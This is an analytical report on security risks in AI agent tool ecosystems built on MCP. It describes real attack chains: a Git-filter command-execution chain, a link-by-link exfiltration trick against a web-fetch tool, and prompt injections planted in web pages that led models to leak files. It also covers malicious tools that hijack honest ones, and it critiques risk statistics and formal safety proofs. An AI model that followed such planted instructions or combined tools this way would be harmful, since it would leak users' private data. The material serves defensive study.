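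A bug in the MCP server run by Asana, which makes project management software, could have let users see data belonging to other organisations. Asana opened the server on 1 May 2025 and found the bug, which no outside attacker had caused, on 4 June. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the exposed information could have included tasks, comments and uploaded files.

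Asana said only that a bug in one of its AI features could have exposed customer data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks, which is the longest likely period because it assumes that the bug existed from launch. Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, so the case cannot be traced to sessions or any other particular mechanism. It does show that a server can identify a user correctly and still return another customer's data. UpGuard (2025) notes that the exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to reach, so narrower permissions would have reduced the amount of data at risk.

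### Headers that disagree with the message

Each request to a remote server now repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header, a labelled line that precedes the message body. Companies often place a gateway in front of their servers to block or limit requests, and the header lets the gateway do this without reading the body. An attacker could write `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. If the gateway checked only the header and the server read only the body, the gateway would approve a search and the server would delete a file.

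The specification therefore requires the server to reject any request in which the two disagree. The rule protects only servers that implement it, and older versions of the protocol lacked it. Gateways that make decisions from these headers should also check the protocol version and refuse requests that use older versions, though operators may be reluctant to do this while customers still use older clients.

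Server developers can also have the client copy chosen tool arguments into headers. A gateway can use a region argument, for example, to pick a machine. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that if a developer chooses an argument that holds a password or key, every gateway and logging system along the way can record it.

### Interfaces supplied by the server

An extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or dashboard, for the host to display inside the conversation. A malicious server could use this to imitate the host's login form. An honest server can also be a risk if its page displays text from strangers without removing code from it. A customer might enter a script as their name in the web shop, and the script would run when the developer opened a dashboard of recent orders. This attack is called *stored cross-site scripting* and has long been known on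 ordinary websites.

The host has to display these pages in a *sandboxed frame*, which the browser isolates from the rest of the window so that a page cannot read the surrounding conversation or steal the host's cookies. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* adds that the host can review page templates before showing them, record every message from the page and require the user's approval for actions. The frame doesn't stop a page from showing a false message or reading what the user types there.

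The page also has to declare which outside addresses it will contact, and the browser blocks all others, according to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*. In the dashboard example, this could prevent the customer's script from sending the orders to an unlisted website. The protection is much weaker against a malicious server, because the server's author writes the list and can include their own address. The host would have to refuse that address or warn the user.

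## How reasonable tools combine into an unsafe system

Before December 2025, neither the Git server nor the file server could run an attacker's program by itself. The `git_init` defect let the Git server create a repository in any directory, but the server had no tool for writing text of the attacker's choice to a file. The file server could write any text inside its allowed directories, but it could not make a file executable, which an operating system requires before it will run the file as a program. Researchers at Cyata found that an attacker who could influence an assistant connected to both servers could still run commands.

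The researchers first considered Git *hooks*, scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as just before a commit. The file server could write a hook, but Git does not run hooks that lack execute permission. The researchers then looked for a feature that runs code without that permission, and found *filters*. A filter is a command, named in the repository's settings, that Git applies to a file's contents when someone adds the file to the next commit or restores it from the project's history. Developers use filters for jobs such as tidying formatting. Git passes the command to the shell, which can read a script as ordinary text, so none of the attacker's files has to be executable.

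The attack ran as follows:

1. The Git server creates a repository in a directory where the file server can write.
2. The file server writes settings that define a filter, and a second file that lists which files the filter applies to.
3. The file server saves the attacker's script and a harmless file that matches the list.
4. The Git server adds the harmless file to the next commit. Git applies the filter, and the shell runs the script.

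Only the first step relied on a coding defect. Git is designed to run filters, the file server is designed to write files, and adding a file to a commit is a routine request for a Git server. The maintainers removed `git_init`, which stopped attackers from turning an arbitrary directory into a repository. But the web shop's developer has given both servers access to a project that is already a repository. An attacker could apparently skip the first step there and have the file server edit the repository's existing settings, unless the file server or the host blocks those edits.

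Cyata notes that some ways of writing files have become more restricted since the research. It advises users to install the update and check which servers they run together. That check has to include the host, because many code editors have a built-in function for writing files, which would have worked just as well for the attacker as the file server did.

### Searching for dangerous sequences

A program that analyses source code normally follows calls between functions, so it would have found no connection between the two servers, because neither calls the other. In a tool chain, the model chooses the order of calls at run time, and data passes from tool to tool through files, shared settings or the conversation. *Agent Smith in Action* describes SCAN-MCP, a system that tries to reconstruct these connections within a single server.

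SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool and collects the server's own functions that the tool uses. A language model then lists the tool's *sources*, where outside data can enter, and its *sinks*, the sensitive operations the data might reach, such as running a command or sending a network request.

Next, the system builds a graph with one node for each tool. For every ordered pair of tools A and B, the model judges whether A's output or side effects could feed into B, and whether A could create a condition that B needs to work. If it answers yes to either, the system draws an arrow from A to B. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so one with 22 tools requires 462 checks. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, and a check costs about $0.0004, so the method is affordable at scale.

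Ordinary code then searches the graph for paths. A path becomes a candidate only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It starts at a tool that accepts untrusted input.
- It ends at a tool that can affect the server or send data over the network.
- Data passes along at least one of its arrows.
- It contains at most four tools.

For each candidate, the model writes out the tool calls and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file or a running process. Candidates that pass this step become *reports*. SCAN-MCP applies similar steps to single tools, without the graph.

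The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422, or 31%, were tool chains.

| Type of flaw | Reports | Tool chains | Share that are tool chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control, such as overly broad file access | 9,111 | 4,178 | 46% |
| Injection, such as command execution | 8,669 | 2,285 | 26% |
| Insecure design | 3,617 | 1,070 | 30% |
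| Server-side request forgery | 3,067 | 231 | 8% |
| Others | 2,659 | 658 | 25% |

The low share for request forgery makes sense because the attack needs only one tool that accepts an address and fetches its contents. File access more often depends on something another tool has set up.

### What the 100-server check confirmed

Each SCAN-MCP report is only a model's prediction, so the researchers checked the 150 reports about a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and source catalogue. Analysts installed the servers on isolated virtual machines, made the calls and looked for the predicted effects. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about tool chains. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers.

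The last tool in each of the 19 chains might have been dangerous alone, so the researchers tested whether the earlier calls were necessary. For each chain, they restored the same clean starting state and called only the last tool, with the same privileges, trying valid, repeated and encoded inputs. These calls reproduced none of the 19 effects. A more inventive input might have worked in some cases, but the result is good evidence that the earlier calls mattered.

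Three existing scanners, set up to examine one tool at a time, reported no chains in the same sample. The model that SCAN-MCP uses for reasoning found six of the 19 when it received the raw code without the graph. SCAN-MCP's own filters removed eight working chains. When the researchers switched the filters off, it reported 96 chains instead of 20, and analysts confirmed 27 of them. The 100 servers therefore contained at least 27 working chains.

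The 31% is a share of reports, not of servers or tools. Nine servers in a sample of 100 is closer to a measure of prevalence, but it counts only chains that SCAN-MCP reported, and with a sample this small the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The sample also represents large servers poorly. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 that the analysts checked. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, and many may have changed or been abandoned since.

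SCAN-MCP excludes chains that cross from one server to another, so it could not have found the attack on the Git and file servers. The analysts also made the tool calls themselves, so their tests show that a server permits a dangerous sequence but do not measure how often a hostile web page or e-mail could cause a model to carry it out.

### Two chains in detail

One of the study's confirmed chains combines two tools on a server that runs terminal commands. The `execute_command` tool rejects any command that contains a forbidden word, such as the deletion command `rm`. The `write_file` tool saves text to disk. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that contains `rm`, then have `execute_command` run the script. The command contains the script's name but not `rm`, so the check allows it.

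A weak blocklist explains much of this case. Many programs other than `rm` can delete files, so an attacker could probably bypass a list of forbidden words with a single call, much as OX Security's researchers got past Flowise's filter. A tool that runs almost any command is dangerous even if the server can't write files.

A longer list of forbidden words would not block the chain, because the dangerous words are in the script, not in the command. The developer would have to stop `execute_command` from running scripts, or at least from running any script in a directory that `write_file` can change. A developer who tested `execute_command` alone would have no reason to think of the directory restriction.

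The study's other example is a server for controlling a web browser, with tools to open a page, click on it and upload a file. The assistant opens an attacker's website, clicks the button for choosing a file and uploads `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. In the researchers' test, the file reached the attacker's address. Opening pages and clicking buttons seem to affect only the browser, and uploading files to a website is normal. The combination is dangerous because the upload tool can read any file on the machine and the attacker's page determines where the file goes.

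The server's developers at first ruled the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths. A developer can therefore sometimes break a chain by restricting a single tool, even when no tool is defective on its own. However, a browser assistant that can upload only from one folder is less useful, and the files in that folder are still exposed.

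### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

Nobody can list every dangerous sequence in advance, but attacks that steal data share a structure, the "lethal trifecta" that made the GitHub attack possible. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against any set of tools that together provide private data, untrusted content and an outward channel (a way to send information where the attacker can read it).

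The attack in the web shop example needed a password file to steal, commit messages from strangers to carry the attacker's instructions to the model, and a published repository to expose the stolen passwords.

The condition applies to all the tools connected in a session, whether they come from one server or several. An e-mail server can meet it alone because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send replies. In other cases, a user adds a server that supplies the missing capability. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A company can close an outward channel in its own product, but it cannot foresee what a user will connect to that product.

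Ways for data to leave a system are also hard to recognise. Any web request can carry stolen data in its address, so loading an image may be enough to leak it. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose assistant could e-mail the user without approval. Although these e-mails went only to the user's own inbox, the inbox displayed images from outside websites, so a manipulated assistant could write a message that leaked links to the user's files as soon as the user opened it.

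Anthropic had designed the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat program to prevent such leaks. The tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched, so the model could not make up an address containing private data. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to get round this with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. The site told the assistant to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The order of the visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

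The three-part condition covers only theft. An attacker who uses the terminal server to delete files needs no outward channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three similar properties, but its third is the ability either to communicate externally or to change a system's state, so it also covers deleting files.

### Chains that cross servers

If few servers provide all three capabilities alone, most of the danger must come from using several servers together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Mind Your Server*, examined 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model identified 5,666 tools that seemed to provide at least one of the capabilities. The researchers then ran these tools in Cursor and confirmed that 1,062 did.

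| Capability | Servers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Fetching content that an attacker could have written | 128 |
| Reading private data | 155 |
| Sending data out | 96 |
| All three | 2 |

In all, 370 servers (27%) provided at least one of the three capabilities. Only two provided all three, so someone who reviewed the servers one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them could not enable theft on their own. These are minimum figures, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others would not run.

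The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools. Nine combined tools from different servers, and one used three tools from a single server for Microsoft 365. In a typical test, the user asked Cursor to fetch a web page where the researchers had planted instructions for the model to read private data with the second tool and send it out with the third. The researchers set Cursor to run tools without asking for approval and tried each chain ten times.

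Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, with eight leaks in ten attempts, fetched a page, read a local file and sent an e-mail. The one that never worked required copying entries from a work planner into the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead when the tools seem to belong to the same task. A single chain of unrelated tools is thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible because an instruction to put work plans in a music folder looks odd.

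They also tested the most successful chain on seven models or model settings, with three wordings of the instructions and up to five hosts. Adding up their results for each model gives these totals:

| Model | Leaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
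| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

Zhao and colleagues found that a model usually behaved similarly in every host. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with nine of its 12 leaks occurring in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no leaks, but the tests used three fixed wordings that nobody revised after a failure. Some of the attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

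Newer systems have done better. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding assistant. In this mode, the software decides which actions to block so that the user does not have to approve each one. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. He welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions to download files with a helper program before running its tests. The step looks routine, but the helper program could steal the user's data. The assistant would see no suspicious sequence of tool calls, because the theft would happen inside a program it had been told to run.

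### Malicious tools that attach themselves to honest ones

The planted pages in that study exploited only legitimate tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the user's collection already contains one malicious tool, and examines what that tool can do to the others. The attack resembles tool shadowing, but the malicious tool's description need not tell the model to do anything suspicious. It only has to offer a service that another tool seems to need.

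One of the researchers' targets was a YouTube search tool that takes a comma-separated list as input. They wrote a second tool, presented as a way to prepare such lists, and the model called it before each search. It did prepare the list, but it could also replace a search for a political candidate with one for scandals about that candidate. Another malicious tool was presented as a way to check that a location was correctly written and matched the user's current position. To use it, the model had to send it the user's address.

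Li and colleagues automated the attack with a program called Chord and tried it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries for building agents. They report in the study's first version that a malicious tool could insert itself before or after 50 of the 66, collect data connected with 48 of them, and falsify the input or output of 45. In one run, it changed a request for Netflix's share price into one for Nike's, which could have led a trading program to buy the wrong shares.

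These rates are high partly because the researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five attempts. The tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and tools from the two libraries rather than MCP servers. The same method should work through MCP, since an MCP host also gives the model tool descriptions by different authors together. The success rate with current models may be quite different, though.

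Four existing defences made little difference in a test on ten of the tools. The malicious tool got the model to call it before its target in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. None of the defences reduced the rate at which it collected data. Some of them search tool results for hidden instructions, and another removes tools that the task does not need. A tool that offers to format a search query may get past both kinds, because it contains no obvious instruction and seems relevant to the task.

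### Does the risk reach 92% with ten servers?

The most widely quoted figures on combined risk come from Pynt, a company that sells security software for APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef checked whether 281 popular set-ups accepted input from an untrusted source and whether they offered a sensitive capability, such as running code or writing files. According to Pynt's press release (2025), 13% did the first, 72% did the second and 9% did both. Pynt puts the risk at 9% with one server, 36% with two, 52% with three and 92% with ten.

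An e-mail reader and a tool for running code might each have only one of the two properties, but a user who connects both tools has both properties in one system. The risk should therefore be calculated as the chance that a collection of servers includes each property at least once, whether in the same server or in different ones. If each of ten servers had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous on its own, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%, but this figure leaves out the danger from combining servers.

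A collection of *n* servers lacks this combination if none of them accepts untrusted input or none has a sensitive capability. Let *u* be the share of servers that accept untrusted input, *s* the share with a sensitive capability and *z* the share with neither. If the user picks servers at random, the risk is:

```
risk = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ + zⁿ
```

The last term is needed because the formula twice subtracts the collections in which no server has either property. With Pynt's published shares, *u* is 0.13 and *s* is 0.72. The share with neither property is 1 − (0.13 + 0.72 − 0.09), or 0.24, where 0.09 is the share with both. For ten servers the formula gives 75%.

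The published shares therefore do not yield 92%. A different reading does. Suppose that 72% of servers had *only* a sensitive capability, 13% *only* untrusted input, 9% both and the remaining 6% neither. Then *u* is 0.22, *s* is 0.81 and *z* is 0.06, and the results match Pynt's figures for every number of servers:

| Servers | Separate 9% risks | Pairing, with the shares as published | Pairing, with three separate groups | Pynt's figure |
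|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

*MCP Poses Security Risks*, which gives the figure for five servers, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula. The close match makes it very likely that Pynt used this one with three separate groups. Either the company described its shares wrongly, and 22% of the set-ups accepted untrusted input, or it counted the overlapping servers twice and overstated the risk. The second explanation is more likely because, according to the press release, 9% "combined both above traits", but confirming it would require the underlying data.

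Even if the 92% figure is correct, it is the share of random collections in which the two properties occur together, not the chance that somebody attacks the user or that the attack works. VentureBeat reported that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation", and Pynt also calls the figure an exploitation risk in its own summary of the research. Yosef did demonstrate that some combinations can be exploited. In one, a web-scraping tool fetched a malicious page, and the host passed the page's instructions to a tool that ran commands.

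The result also depends heavily on what counts as a dangerous property. Pynt found a sensitive capability in 72% of the set-ups because it counted basic file operations as sensitive. A stricter calculation uses server counts from Zhao and colleagues, who confirmed each capability by running the tools. If a user picked ten of their 1,360 servers at random, the chance of getting all three capabilities needed for data theft would be about 21%.

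Neither percentage is a good guide for a particular user, because people choose servers for the tasks they want done. Someone who wants an assistant to read web pages, work with local files and send e-mail needs only three servers, and together those three always provide untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.

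## What can be proved about combinations of tools

For those three servers, the conclusion follows from the rule that untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out together make theft possible. A computer can apply many such rules to a list of tools and work out everything an attacker could reach with them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this mathematically and proves that two sets of tools that are each safe can be unsafe together. That proof is short and correct, but three of the paper's other claims are wrong.

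### Capabilities, rules and closure

In the model, a *capability* is anything a system can do, such as write a file. A *rule* specifies one or more required capabilities and what becomes available when all of them are present. Once a capability is available, it stays available. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the rules can eventually add to it.

A program computes a closure by finding a rule whose requirements are all in the set, adding the rule's result to the set, and repeating until no rule adds anything new. Spera's version counts how many requirements each rule still lacks, so it does not have to reread every rule after each addition. Its running time grows in proportion to the total size of the rules.

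The analyst also chooses one or more *forbidden outcomes*, such as an attacker running their own commands. A set is *safe* if its closure contains none of them. A set can be safe in this sense and still leak data if the analyst did not list leaks as forbidden.

Rules only add capabilities, so a starting set can reach everything that any of its subsets can. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe.

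### Two safe sets that are unsafe together

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*. The outcome *f* is forbidden, and the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. The closures are:

```
cl({u1})     = {u1}            safe
cl({u2})     = {u2}            safe
cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}     unsafe
```

Neither capability alone satisfies the rule, but the two together do. Checking each set separately therefore cannot establish that their union is safe.

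Two sets of capabilities can together reach a capability that neither could reach alone only if some rule has at least two requirements. If every rule had just one, an analyst could trace any reachable capability back, step by step, to a single capability in the combined starting set. That starting capability came from one of the two original sets, so that set could have reached the same result alone. An ordinary graph, with arrows from one capability to another, can represent a joint requirement only if the analyst adds an extra node for the combination.

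A simplified version of Cyata's attack on the Git server and the file server needs two rules:

```
create repository + write file               ->  set a filter
set a filter + write file + stage a file     ->  run commands
```

Staging a file adds it to the next commit. The Git server could create repositories and stage files, but both rules also require writing a file. The file server could write files but could not create repositories or stage files, so each server alone was safe under these rules. With both connected, an attacker could set a filter under the first rule and run commands under the second.

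Without `git_init`, the pair is safe under these two rules. But if an analyst adds the web shop's existing repository to the starting set, and adds a rule that an existing repository plus writing a file is enough to set a filter, the pair is unsafe again. Both calculations are correct, but the second set of rules describes the developer's machine better.

Spera acknowledges that the idea is much older than AI agents. Logicians call rules of this form *Horn clauses*, and van Emden and Kowalski described the same closure calculation for them in 1976. Security researchers have studied attacks that combine separate privileges for decades. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the model in Datalog, an established language for rules and database queries.

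An attacker can also split a joint requirement between tools in several ways. According to *Safety as Computation* (2026), a rule with *k* requirements that leads to a forbidden outcome creates at least 2^(*k*−1) − 1 unsafe pairs, which is the number of ways to divide the requirements between two sets. Each set is safe on its own if no smaller group of requirements is enough to produce the outcome. The three-part condition for data theft can be divided in three ways, because any one of the capabilities can be on a different server from the other two. A rule with ten requirements can be divided in 511 ways.

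Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. The theorem rules out only one test, checking whether a component can reach a forbidden outcome alone. A stricter test works, in which a company draws up a single list of approved capabilities and checks that the closure of the whole list is safe. Any collection of servers that offer only listed capabilities is then safe, because their combined capabilities are a subset of the list. The drawback is that this test rejects some harmless servers. In the Git example, the list could not include both writing files and staging files in an existing repository, even for users who would never connect two such servers.

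### Three claims that do not hold

An unsafe set is *minimal* if removing any one of its capabilities makes it safe. Minimal sets show a developer exactly which combinations to break up. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is *coNP-complete*, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim.

A program can use the definition to check quickly whether a set B of capabilities is unsafe while all its smaller subsets are safe. It first computes cl(B) and checks that it contains a forbidden outcome. Then, for each member of B, it checks that the closure of B without that member is safe. It doesn't need to test smaller subsets, because every subset of a safe set is safe. The method takes |B| + 1 closure computations, where |B| is the number of capabilities in B, so a set of ten takes 11.

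The claim could therefore be true only if P = NP, which means roughly that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. Spera's proof starts from a related problem about minimal sets, which it treats as coNP-complete, but the same method of removing one member at a time also solves that problem quickly.

Another claim, which *Safety as Computation* also repeats, is that the growth of the closure is *submodular*, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. If so, two capabilities together could never add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Spera's own three-element example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ and *u*₂ each add one capability alone but add three together.

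The error matters because Spera uses diminishing returns to guarantee that a *greedy* method, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose that capabilities *a* and *b* unlock 100 others together but nothing separately, while *c* and *d* each unlock one other. If the method may choose two, it picks *c* and *d* and gains four capabilities in total. The best choice, *a* and *b*, gains 102.

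The paper also contains a "first-step lemma", which states that any capability an agent can safely add must be the only missing requirement of some rule. A capability that no rule uses is a counterexample, since adding it changes nothing else and it is not a missing requirement of any rule. The lemma also fails for a rule with two missing requirements, because neither is the only one missing.

Spera uses this lemma to prove that the "Safe Audit Surface", a map of everything an agent can safely acquire, is complete. An analyst can still find every safe single addition by adding each candidate separately and computing the closure. None of these errors affects the proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

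### Combinations that multiply

If the rules are known, it is easy to check whether one set of tools is safe, but listing every minimal unsafe set can be impossible in practice because the number of such sets can grow exponentially.

Suppose a forbidden outcome has 10 requirements, and two different tools can supply each one. An attacker needs one tool from each pair, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets from 20 tools. With 30 requirements and 60 tools, there are more than a billion. Spera proposes computing a list of these sets in advance and comparing each new collection of tools with it, but for a large system the list could be too long to store. A host that only needs to know whether the user's current tools are safe can compute one closure instead.

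Finding the smallest unsafe set of tools can also be hard. When one tool can meet several requirements, choosing the fewest tools that cover them all is the *hitting set problem*, which has no known fast general solution.

The order of calls multiplies the possibilities further. SCAN-MCP's 462 pairwise checks for a server with 22 tools cost about 18 cents. The same server allows 22 × 21 × 20 × 19, or 175,560, sequences of four different tools. If checking a sequence cost as much as checking a pair, checking them all would cost about $70. With 100 tools, there are about 94 million such sequences, and checking them would cost nearly $38,000. These totals exclude sequences that call the same tool twice and different arguments to the same tool.

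The closure calculation avoids this growth by ignoring order, which works because capabilities never disappear in the model. Real tools do remove things, so if one step of an attack deletes a file that a later step needs, the closure may include an outcome that no actual sequence can produce. Such errors cause false alarms but don't hide attacks.

The model also cannot represent a safeguard as a capability that prevents something. If a server refuses to write Git settings, for example, the analyst has to remove or change the rule that depends on writing them, and the result is then correct only if the refusal always works.

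### Rules that nobody has written down

A missing rule is more serious than a slow calculation because it makes the closure too small, so an unsafe set of tools can pass the check. Before Cyata's research, someone writing rules for the Git server might well have included hooks but not filters, and the pair of servers could then have passed. Links through shared folders, saved settings or browser sessions are also easy to overlook.

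The model's choice of calls adds further uncertainty. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that machine-learning components lack explicit specifications, which makes harmful interactions hard to predict. A developer can specify which directories a file server may open, but nobody can give an equally exact account of what a model will do after reading a web page. Instead of predicting the model's behaviour, a cautious analyst can assume that it may make any call its tools permit, but many useful combinations of tools then count as unsafe.

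Doshi and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A calendar assistant has three tools, which list events, change events and send e-mail. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. All three tools work correctly, but the assistant moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its message to the user's colleagues.

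The researchers described this assistant in Alloy, a language for writing logical models that a program can check. They labelled the data as private or public and the tools by what they can do, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks when the tools were unrestricted, but found none after the researchers added their restrictions. Harmless sequences, such as moving a meeting and telling the participants, were still possible.

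The proof applies to a small formal model with one set of labelled tools and a limited number of steps. It also depends on the labels being correct. If a calendar server marked the medical appointment as public, the restrictions would let it through. Alloy checks the description of the tools, not their code, so a flaw like the Git server's unchecked path could still break the guarantee.

Another approach is to extract rules from records of tool use. Spera did this for 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities together. An automated method identified these steps, and two people who labelled a sample from one benchmark largely agreed with each other. The result suggests that such steps are common in ordinary work, so a model with only one-to-one links would often be wrong. The study didn't measure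 how often the combinations are dangerous.

Records of ordinary work are also unlikely to contain the rules that matter most for security. For example, a million normal Git sessions might never include an attacker's filter. Spera's abstract states how many records would be enough to learn the rules, but the paper's closing discussion describes this as an open problem.

### Systems that create new objects

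The closure model has a fixed list of capabilities, but a running system creates new files, processes and accounts. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that when systems can create new things in this way, no program can correctly decide whether each possible system is safe.

Their model is a table called an *access matrix*. Each row is a *subject*, such as a process, and each column is an *object*, such as a file or another subject. A cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as reading or owning it. The table changes through *commands*. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it.

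A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that lacks it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Because Sam could always give Joe access on purpose, Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. They count even temporary access as a leak, since a program could copy a file while it has the right to read it.

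The proof uses *Turing machines*, simple mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists have long known that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how an access matrix can imitate any such machine:

1. One subject represents each cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which puts them in order.
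2. A right that a subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the cell that the machine is reading and the machine's current state.
3. For each move the machine can make, a command checks the current rights and replaces them with the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.
4. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

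A program that could decide safety for every access matrix could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state. No program can do this, so the safety question is *undecidable*.

The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, but that they would need to study individual or restricted cases. The table combines their results with those in a set of UC Davis notes, *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017).

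| Restriction on the commands | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and commands check up to two conditions | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and commands check one condition | Yes |
| Commands check one condition and may delete rights, but destroy nothing | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but probably slowly if the commands can vary |
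| Commands create nothing | Yes, but probably slowly |

These restrictions are severe. For instance, if each command performs only one operation, no command can both create a file and make someone its owner. Harrison and colleagues themselves called such systems "not terribly realistic".

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns its main theorem. The first is in the analysis of single-operation commands, which assumed that deletions never help to cause a leak. But if the table's only cell already contains the right, a command can leak the right there only after another command has deleted it. Tripunitara and Li gave a new proof of the original conclusion. The second error concerns leaks to one particular object, and they proved that this version of the question is undecidable too.

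The proof relies on commands that create new objects, and an assistant that can create files, repositories and access tokens has such commands. The question is decidable in principle on a real computer, because storage is limited, but Harrison and colleagues showed that it remains very hard even if no command creates anything. An analyst can get a usable answer by treating all new files as one capability, "write file", as in the Git example. This can cause false alarms, because it merges files that may differ in important ways, but it does not miss attacks if the rules are complete.

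### Secrets that leak when systems are connected

Running a command or gaining a right is an event, so an analyst can ask whether it will ever happen. Secrecy is more complicated, because an observer may work out a secret without gaining access to it. McCullough studied this problem for computers that handle both secret and public information. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) reprints his argument, which includes an example of two systems that protect secrets separately but not when combined.

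The example uses a property called *deducibility security*. A system has it if someone who sees only the public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. The two systems, A and B, each count the secret messages they have sent and received. When a system receives or sends a public "stop" signal, it stops counting and publicly reports whether its total is odd or even.

System A is secure on its own because it can send secret messages at any time. If it outputs "odd", an observer can't tell whether the odd number came from secret inputs or from messages that A sent. The same is true of B.

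Now someone connects A and B so that each receives the secret messages the other sends. Both count every message between them. If no secret input arrives from outside, their totals are equal, so both announce "odd" or both announce "even". If A also receives one secret input from outside, the totals differ by one and the announcements disagree. An observer who sees them disagree knows that at least one secret input has arrived. This reveals very little, but other combinations can turn small leaks into large ones.

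*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger property called *restrictiveness*. In a restrictive system, a secret input cannot change anything that affects the system's later public behaviour. In the example, B is not restrictive because a secret input just before "stop" changes its announcement. If every component is restrictive, the connected system is restrictive too.

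The theorem assumes that every component accepts any input at any time, because a refusal could reveal something about the component's state. It also assumes that every input and output has the right secrecy label, and that the components influence each other only through the messages in the model. A shared file that the analyst left out would therefore invalidate the result.

Other researchers studied which kinds of connection cause the trouble. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that several secrecy properties survive when one system only passes its output to the next. Fewer survive *feedback*, in which the second system also sends results back to the first. *Separability*, which requires that secret and public activity have no effect on each other, does survive feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that *non-interference*,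 the requirement that secret activity not affect what public users see, survives connection without feedback. They also gave a method for preserving it when systems are connected with feedback.

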